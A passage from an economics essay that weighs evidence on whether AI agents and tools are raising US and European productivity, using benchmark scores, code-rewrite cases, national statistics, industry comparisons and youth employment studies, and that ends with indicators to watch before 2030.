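Executives in Peck (2026), *AI's anti-change agents*, give a simpler reason: most companies have bought the tools but haven't yet worked out what to do next.

### Jobs that AI completes from start to finish

In most of these studies, a person does the work and AI helps. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) instead gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next-best models it listed.

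No survey of firms has recorded anything like a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, but most of the evidence from firms dates from before that rise or near its start. Freelance projects also suit AI better than most employment does, because the client has already decided what to order and written it down.

The most striking individual cases involve large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Translating the original's roughly 535,000 lines took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

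GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team in support, and the AI bill was about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line. The engineer thought the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two, which for a team of five would be five to ten person-years of work.

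Nobody can have checked these programs by reading them. The Bun rewrite progressed at nearly 49,000 lines a day, and a reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 120 hours to read one day's output. A rewrite can go this fast because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do and automated tests can check whether the new one does it, but most projects start with a vaguer goal. Both companies might also have left the old code alone if a rewrite had still taken years of work, in which case the saving in labour overstates the benefit.

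Firms are starting to use this ability to avoid buying software. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one itself. A firm that does this saves money, but its sales per worker might not change, while the software company's would fall because it lost a sale.

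### Why a tenfold speed-up can add so little

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much faster a computer becomes when only part of its work speeds up. The same rule applies to a job:

output is multiplied by 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes 30% of a job ten times as fast, output rises by 37%, since 1 ÷ (0.70 + 0.03) = 1.37. In a 40-hour week, 12 hours of work shrink to 1.2, and the other 28 don't change.

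| Share of the job affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 1.43 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work that goes into software, so 30% is a realistic figure for the share of a programming job that AI can do. Beyond a certain point, a faster model hardly helps such a job. If AI already does its share ten times as fast, making it instant raises output by only another 4%, while doubling the share raises output by nearly 60%.

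Checking the AI's work is the first thing that reduces the gain. If the worker spends a fifth of the tasks' original time on checking and correcting, the 12 hours shrink to 3.6 instead of 1.2, and output rises by 27%.

A worker also achieves the 37% gain only if she fills the free hours with more of the same job. Someone whose colleagues need a week to approve each piece of work may have nothing more to start on. If she spends half of the 10.8 free hours on additional output and the rest on work that isn't counted as output, her output rises by about 18%. If one employee in ten works this way and the others do not use AI, the firm's output rises by just under 2%. These inputs are invented, but none is extreme, and the result is close to what the finance chiefs reported.

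AI can also change the quality of work. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added, depended on whether they could use AI. A trial that measures only time misses such differences, whether the work gets better or worse, and a firm that measures only sales may miss them too.

The choice of tasks distorts the evidence in both directions. People give AI the work it does best, so savings in transcripts and self-reports are larger than they would be on an average task. In METR's trial, participants kept that kind of work out of the experiment, so the measured savings were too small. The true average for experienced programmers probably lies between the 4–18% measured in the trial and the threefold speed-up reported in the survey. That range is very wide, even though researchers have studied programmers more than any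 other occupation.

### What changes when AI does the whole job

When AI does a whole project, the 70% of the job that limited the gain no longer takes anyone's time. A person still has to explain what is wanted and check the result. If a project takes 20 hours by hand, and briefing and checking the AI takes two, one person can complete ten times as many projects.

That holds only if the AI always succeeds. If it sometimes fails and the person then has to do the whole project by hand, the average time per project is:

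2 hours + share of failures × 20 hours

The table applies this to several success rates, including three that AI models have reached on the Remote Labor Index.

| Share of projects AI does acceptably | Hours of human time per project | Projects completed, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best model, October 2025) | 21.5 | 0.93 times |
| 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 17.8 | 1.12 times |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 13.7 | 1.46 times |
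| 90% | 4 | 5 times |
| 100% | 2 | 10 times |

Handing whole projects to the best model of October 2025, which succeeded on 2.5% of them, would have wasted time, because checking its work would have taken more time than the rare successes saved. In this example, firms break even at a success rate of 10%. At 41.3%, the gain is 46%, not much more than from a tenfold speed-up on 30% of the job. A rise from 41% to 90% would help firms far more than the rise from 2.5% to 41% has.

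The calculation understates the work AI saves in one respect, because it counts failed attempts as saving nothing when they are often usable drafts. If each failure still saved half of the manual work, the best model of November 2026 would already let a person complete 2.5 times as many projects.

A design studio that can finish 2.5 times as many logos gains from this only if it finds 2.5 times as many customers, cuts its prices enough to attract them, or employs fewer designers. Each of these takes longer than switching to a new model, and the programmers who rewrote Bun in 11 days didn't have to do any of them.

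## What output, productivity and employment statistics show so far

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%. Productivity was only 2.4% higher than a year before, and about half of that gain came in the third quarter. Over the previous nine months it had grown at an annual rate of about 1.6%.

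| Period (US businesses outside farming) | Labour productivity growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3 |
| Previous business cycle, 2007–19 | 1.5 |
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |

Growth since late 2019 has been 0.8 percentage points faster than in the previous cycle, but almost the same as the average since 1947. Growth was unusually weak in the 2010s, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal.

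Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the past year their hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, much less than productivity. Forecasters who expect heavy automation also expect labour's share to fall, but the share had been falling gradually for about two decades before ChatGPT, so a new low is weak evidence that AI is automating work.

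### Growth after allowing for more equipment

Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the gains from additional equipment. The San Francisco Fed also adjusts it for how hard firms are using their workers and machines. For example, a restaurant that fills its empty tables produces more per waiter even though its methods haven't improved.

Utilization-adjusted TFP has grown much more slowly than labour productivity in recent years. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides the past into periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model estimates a 57% chance that the United States is in a fast period based on labour productivity, but only a 21% chance based on adjusted TFP. Poleg's chart in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* extends the adjusted TFP series to June 2026 and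 still shows no sustained acceleration.

The late 1990s boom began similarly, with labour productivity growing faster than TFP from about mid-1996. With data only up to 1997, estimates from the same model would have left it uncertain whether a boom was under way. Weak TFP growth is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet made the economy much more efficient, but poor evidence that it won't do so by 2030.

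### Why buying chips raises GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. It would rise by the same amount even if nobody used the computers. Any benefit from using them comes later, when AI companies sell services or their customers produce more.

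This kind of spending is now large enough to affect national growth. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). That estimate put GDP growth at 3.4%, which statisticians later raised to 4.3% (Mutikani, 2026).

Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) cites a report's estimate of around a third. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

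The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so estimates of its contribution to growth depend on which kinds of spending they include and how they treat imports. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted imports. They found a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they rose sharply.

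Even a correct figure for AI's contribution would not show how much GDP would fall without it. Builders who work on data centres cannot build houses at the same time. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. But Baker also thinks gains in share prices, which owe a lot to AI, have encouraged people to spend more.

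The investment boom can also raise measured labour productivity even if workers have not become more efficient. Output grew by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter, and hours worked by 0.2%. If AI-related spending supplied a third of the growth in output and needed hardly any labour, the rest of the economy's output grew by about 1.7% and its productivity by about 1.5%, the same as in the previous business cycle. This is an extreme case, since building data centres and writing software take labour, but it shows that the boom could explain most of the recent improvement.

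### Weak hiring, the business cycle and revisions

Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, and employment fell in November. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) suggests that recent productivity growth "has more to do with math" than with AI, because output per hour rises whenever output grows and hours do not. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not explain how firms produced more without more hours. They may have used AI, or met a temporary rise in demand by working existing staff harder.

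Longer job tenure is another possible reason for rising productivity. Many Americans found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed in them, and people get better at a job with practice. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics gave this explanation in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), and also cited investment in equipment and research.

Revisions have repeatedly changed what the statistics show. In early 2026, statisticians cut their estimate of 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson then estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 and argued that AI's effect had become visible. The Nightly put growth that year at about 1.9%. The jobs revision explains little of this gap, because the 403,000 jobs it removed are only about 0.25% of US employment.

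Growth over the previous twelve months was 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026), about 2% in the second. Furman came to agree with Brynjolfsson in March. By August, Klein was writing that the excitement rested more on expectations than on hard data. The third-quarter revision will probably change some minds again, although the 2.4% growth over the year is close to the middle of the range between 2% and 2.9%.

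The strongest objection to crediting AI with faster productivity growth is that the pickup began before ChatGPT was released. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates it from mid-2022, several months before the release, when investment in AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Neither paper rules out a growing contribution since then.

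### Are industries that use AI growing faster?

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should be largest in the industries where it can do the most work. In the Dallas Fed study *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, Davis finds that productivity in information, finance and professional services has grown 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. These three sectors account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of national productivity gains.

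Those figures imply that the three sectors produce about a quarter of output, so their two-point lead over other industries adds about half a point a year to national growth. But industries of this kind were already growing faster. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports average growth of 2.9% a year between 1998 and 2021 for AI-intensive industries and 1.2% for others, a lead of 1.7 points. If AI accounts for only the remaining 0.3 points of today's lead, it adds less than a tenth of a point a year to national growth. This estimate is rough because the two studies group industries differently.

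Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis made the most formal attempt to remove such pre-existing differences. They called an industry AI-intensive if it was in the quarter of sectors where the most firms used AI in 2022. They then measured how much growth in AI-intensive industries changed after 2021 and subtracted the change in other industries.

| Average growth, % a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
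|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

By this method, AI intensity is associated with 1.3 percentage points more labour productivity growth and 2.1 points more TFP growth. But the table shows that nearly all of the labour productivity effect comes from a slump in the other industries, while AI-intensive industries barely improved on their own earlier growth. The effect is also no longer statistically significant when Highfill and Samuels choose the AI-intensive industries by their AI use in 2018. And ChatGPT was available for only about half of their "after" period.

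Using data up to mid-2025, Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026) that an industry with 10 percentage points more AI adoption typically had productivity growth 2 percentage points higher. Differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, but only 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though the information sector uses AI much more.

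In Syverson's own comparison of industries, greater AI use is linked to a larger pickup in productivity growth, but the link could easily be chance. The main exception is retail, where productivity growth picked up a lot despite low AI use. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, but he warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit. Retail is also a large employer, so any explanation of the national improvement has to include it.

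### Europe

Davis finds no link between industries' exposure to AI and their recent productivity growth in the European Union as a whole. AI can do the same tasks in a German bank as in an American one, so Europe should show the same pattern as the United States if exposed industries were growing faster for a reason unrelated to AI use, such as a worldwide rise in demand for software.

Europeans also use AI less than Americans do. According to Anthropic's index, working-age people in the EU use Claude about half as much. Within Europe, exposed industries have tended to do better in the countries that use Claude more, and the United States fits the same trend.

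This is some of the best evidence that AI is already affecting productivity, but it is a correlation. Countries that use Claude heavily may also have stronger software companies or easier access to finance. The index also covers only one company's product, whose popularity may vary by country for reasons unrelated to total AI use.

Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues found larger benefits in a survey of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. They estimate that adopting AI raised a firm's labour productivity by 4% on average, according to Alex Imas in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Because better firms may adopt AI first, they matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption to predict its own. About a third of the firms used AI. If those firms produced a third of output, the total gain would be about 1.3%, or roughly a quarter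 of a percentage point a year if spread over five years. Most of the survey period came before ChatGPT, so the result is mainly about older kinds of AI.

### How much of the improvement is AI's?

Since late 2019, American productivity has risen about 5.4% more than it would have at the previous cycle's rate. In July 2026 Furman told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or about a tenth of the extra growth. Even if all of that came after the start of 2024, AI would have added only about 0.2 points a year. Furman still expects AI to help raise productivity growth from 1.5% to around 2.5% a year. In the same article, the INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov denies that AI has raised productivity, and calculates that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

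According to Imas's summary, the St. Louis Fed calculated in 2025 that AI had raised productivity by up to 1.1–1.3% since ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of the total improvement. The calculation relies on workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them, which are often too high.

AI's use as a tool therefore most plausibly adds about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is within the range of modest gains. The upper end roughly matches what the finance chiefs' revenue figures imply for 2025, assuming that firms that do not use AI gained nothing. The agents released during 2026 are too recent for any of these estimates to measure their effect.

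### Employment of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used monthly records up to September 2025 from the payroll company ADP. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15–16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held up.

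The comparison accounts for changes that affect a whole firm. If a bank has a bad year and hires fewer programmers and fewer receptionists, the comparison does not attribute the cut to AI. But a fall in demand for programmers alone, such as the one after the pandemic boom in online services, could still look like an effect of AI.

In a follow-up note, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the jobs most exposed to AI are not the most sensitive to interest rates, so higher rates are unlikely to have caused the decline. They also found that the decline becomes statistically significant only from 2024, which makes their explanation more plausible because few employers could have replaced anyone with the chatbots of 2022.

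Morgan Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records and LinkedIn profiles to show that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Something other than AI must have caused that first rise, and the same cause may have kept raising the risk after the release. They also found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed subjects had higher starting pay and shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, which would be unlikely if demand for their skills had collapsed.

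Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate it. Junior employment then fell at these firms compared with others, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment hardly changed. However, firms that adopt AI may differ from others in other ways. The payroll study found that young workers in Denmark did no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

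Highfill and Samuels found that employment of workers under 25 rose relative to those aged 25–44 in AI-intensive industries in 2022–23, although their relative pay fell. Their data cover whole industries and end before the ADP records show a clear decline, so both results can be right.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab compare how fast the share of workers in each occupation has changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed when earlier technologies spread. They find mostly stability, with no economy-wide disruption.

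This is consistent with the ADP findings. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. If their employment falls by 15%, total employment falls by 0.3%, which would barely change the national mix of occupations. Even if AI did all the work that the lost jobs involved, national productivity would rise by at most about 0.3%, and only once. AI could therefore cause serious problems for new graduates while bringing only modest gains to the economy.

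### How long it takes to tell a small boost from a large one

Suppose AI adds either 0.4 or 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the rate without AI is known. An observer could average the growth of several years and choose whichever figure is closer. Random variation matters less as the number of years rises. For a 5% risk of choosing wrongly:

years needed = (3.29 × σ ÷ difference between the two rates)²

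Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth around its trend. In the United States in recent decades, it has been roughly 1.2 percentage points, or 0.8 in calm periods. With σ at 1.2 and a difference of 1.1 points, the answer is (3.29 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 13 years.

| Yearly variation (σ) | 20% risk of error | 10% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 6 years |
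| 1.2 points | 3.4 years | 8 years | 13 years |

If the boost began in January 2027, the observer would have three years of data by the start of 2030 but, with normal variation, would still have about a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The calculation treats each year's variation as independent. If a bad year usually leads to a rebound, the wait is shorter, but revisions to the data make it longer.

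Productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Over four years, the standard error of average annual growth is 1.2 ÷ √4 = 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point improvement is only slightly larger than one standard error and could easily be luck.

An even bigger problem is that nobody knows how fast productivity would grow without AI. If it would grow at its long-run average of 2.2%, a boost of 0.4 points gives 2.6%, but if it would grow at the previous cycle's 1.5%, a boost of 1.5 points gives 3.0%. Telling 2.6% from 3.0% with a 5% risk of error would take nearly a century, so national productivity figures alone cannot show by 2030 whether Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs is right.

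A transformation could show up quickly in the statistics. If AI added 7 percentage points to annual growth, one year of data would be enough to distinguish that from a 1.5-point boost, with about a 1% risk of error.

### What to watch before 2030

Economists can detect AI's effects sooner with more detailed data, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects many industries at once, so comparing industries partly cancels it out. Shenk proposes tracking wage gaps between occupations, AI adoption in regulated sectors, and research output per dollar. In May 2026 he judged that all three indicators favoured the sceptics.

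For wages, Shenk's test is whether pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain as AI spreads. If they do, AI is learning harder tasks, as Korinek expects. Shenk reads falling pay for copywriters and steady pay for electricians as support for Acemoglu, but that pattern would also fit the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI takes over much office work while robots lag behind. Comparing office jobs with each other would be more informative. If pay falls for copywriters but not for lawyers and managers, that would support Acemoglu's distinction.

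Overall AI adoption in health care is already slightly above average, so a better sign would be whether hospitals let AI replace professional work. Imas describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI support cut radiologists' mammogram readings by 44% and the screening found 29% more cancers. If health systems in many countries drop the usual second reading by 2028, regulation and liability are weaker barriers than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

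Research output is the hardest of the three to measure. Shenk suggests patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and success rates in clinical trials. Patents per dollar could rise just because AI makes patents cheaper to write. Book publishing shows a similar problem. Imas cites a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel in which the number of new titles tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Success rates in clinical trials are harder to inflate, but trials take years. AI's effects appear sooner in mathematics, and Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. But a proof can take a long time to affect economic output.

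The most important sign of explosive growth would be research output that rises with spending on computers even when the number of researchers stays the same. Soto and colleagues suggest another indicator, the gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI. They find fairly steady trends in both groups so far.

The table shows what each position implies. The figures for pay, labour's share and work done with AI come from the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. The productivity figures add each boost from AI to a growth rate without AI of 1.5–2.2%.

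| Indicator | Modest gains | Substantial boost | Transformative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, 2027–29 average | Below 2.7% | 2.5–5.7% | Above 6% |
| Work done with AI, start of 2029 | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| Pay in other jobs relative to cognitive jobs, by 2030 | Up 0.7% | Up 6% | Up 51% |
| Labour's share of income, by 2030 | Down 0.6 points | Down 4 points | Down 15 points |
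| Lead of exposed industries in productivity growth | Stays near 2 points | Widens, then others catch up | Widens sharply |
| AI in regulated sectors | Mostly paperwork | Replaces some professional checks | Makes many decisions alone |
| Research output per dollar | Flat | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising with computing power |

The amount of work done with AI should be the first measure to show which forecast is most accurate, because firms have to use AI before it can affect pay or output. Pay in different occupations should be the next, although it may be hard to interpret, because a shortage of builders for data centres could raise wages outside offices even if AI did little office work.

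Investment in AI is a poor indicator of which forecast is right. Companies that expect large gains may keep investing for several years, whether or not the gains arrive. A slowdown in investment would also be hard to interpret. Soto and colleagues note that it could mean either that companies had built enough computers to meet demand or that they now expected lower returns.
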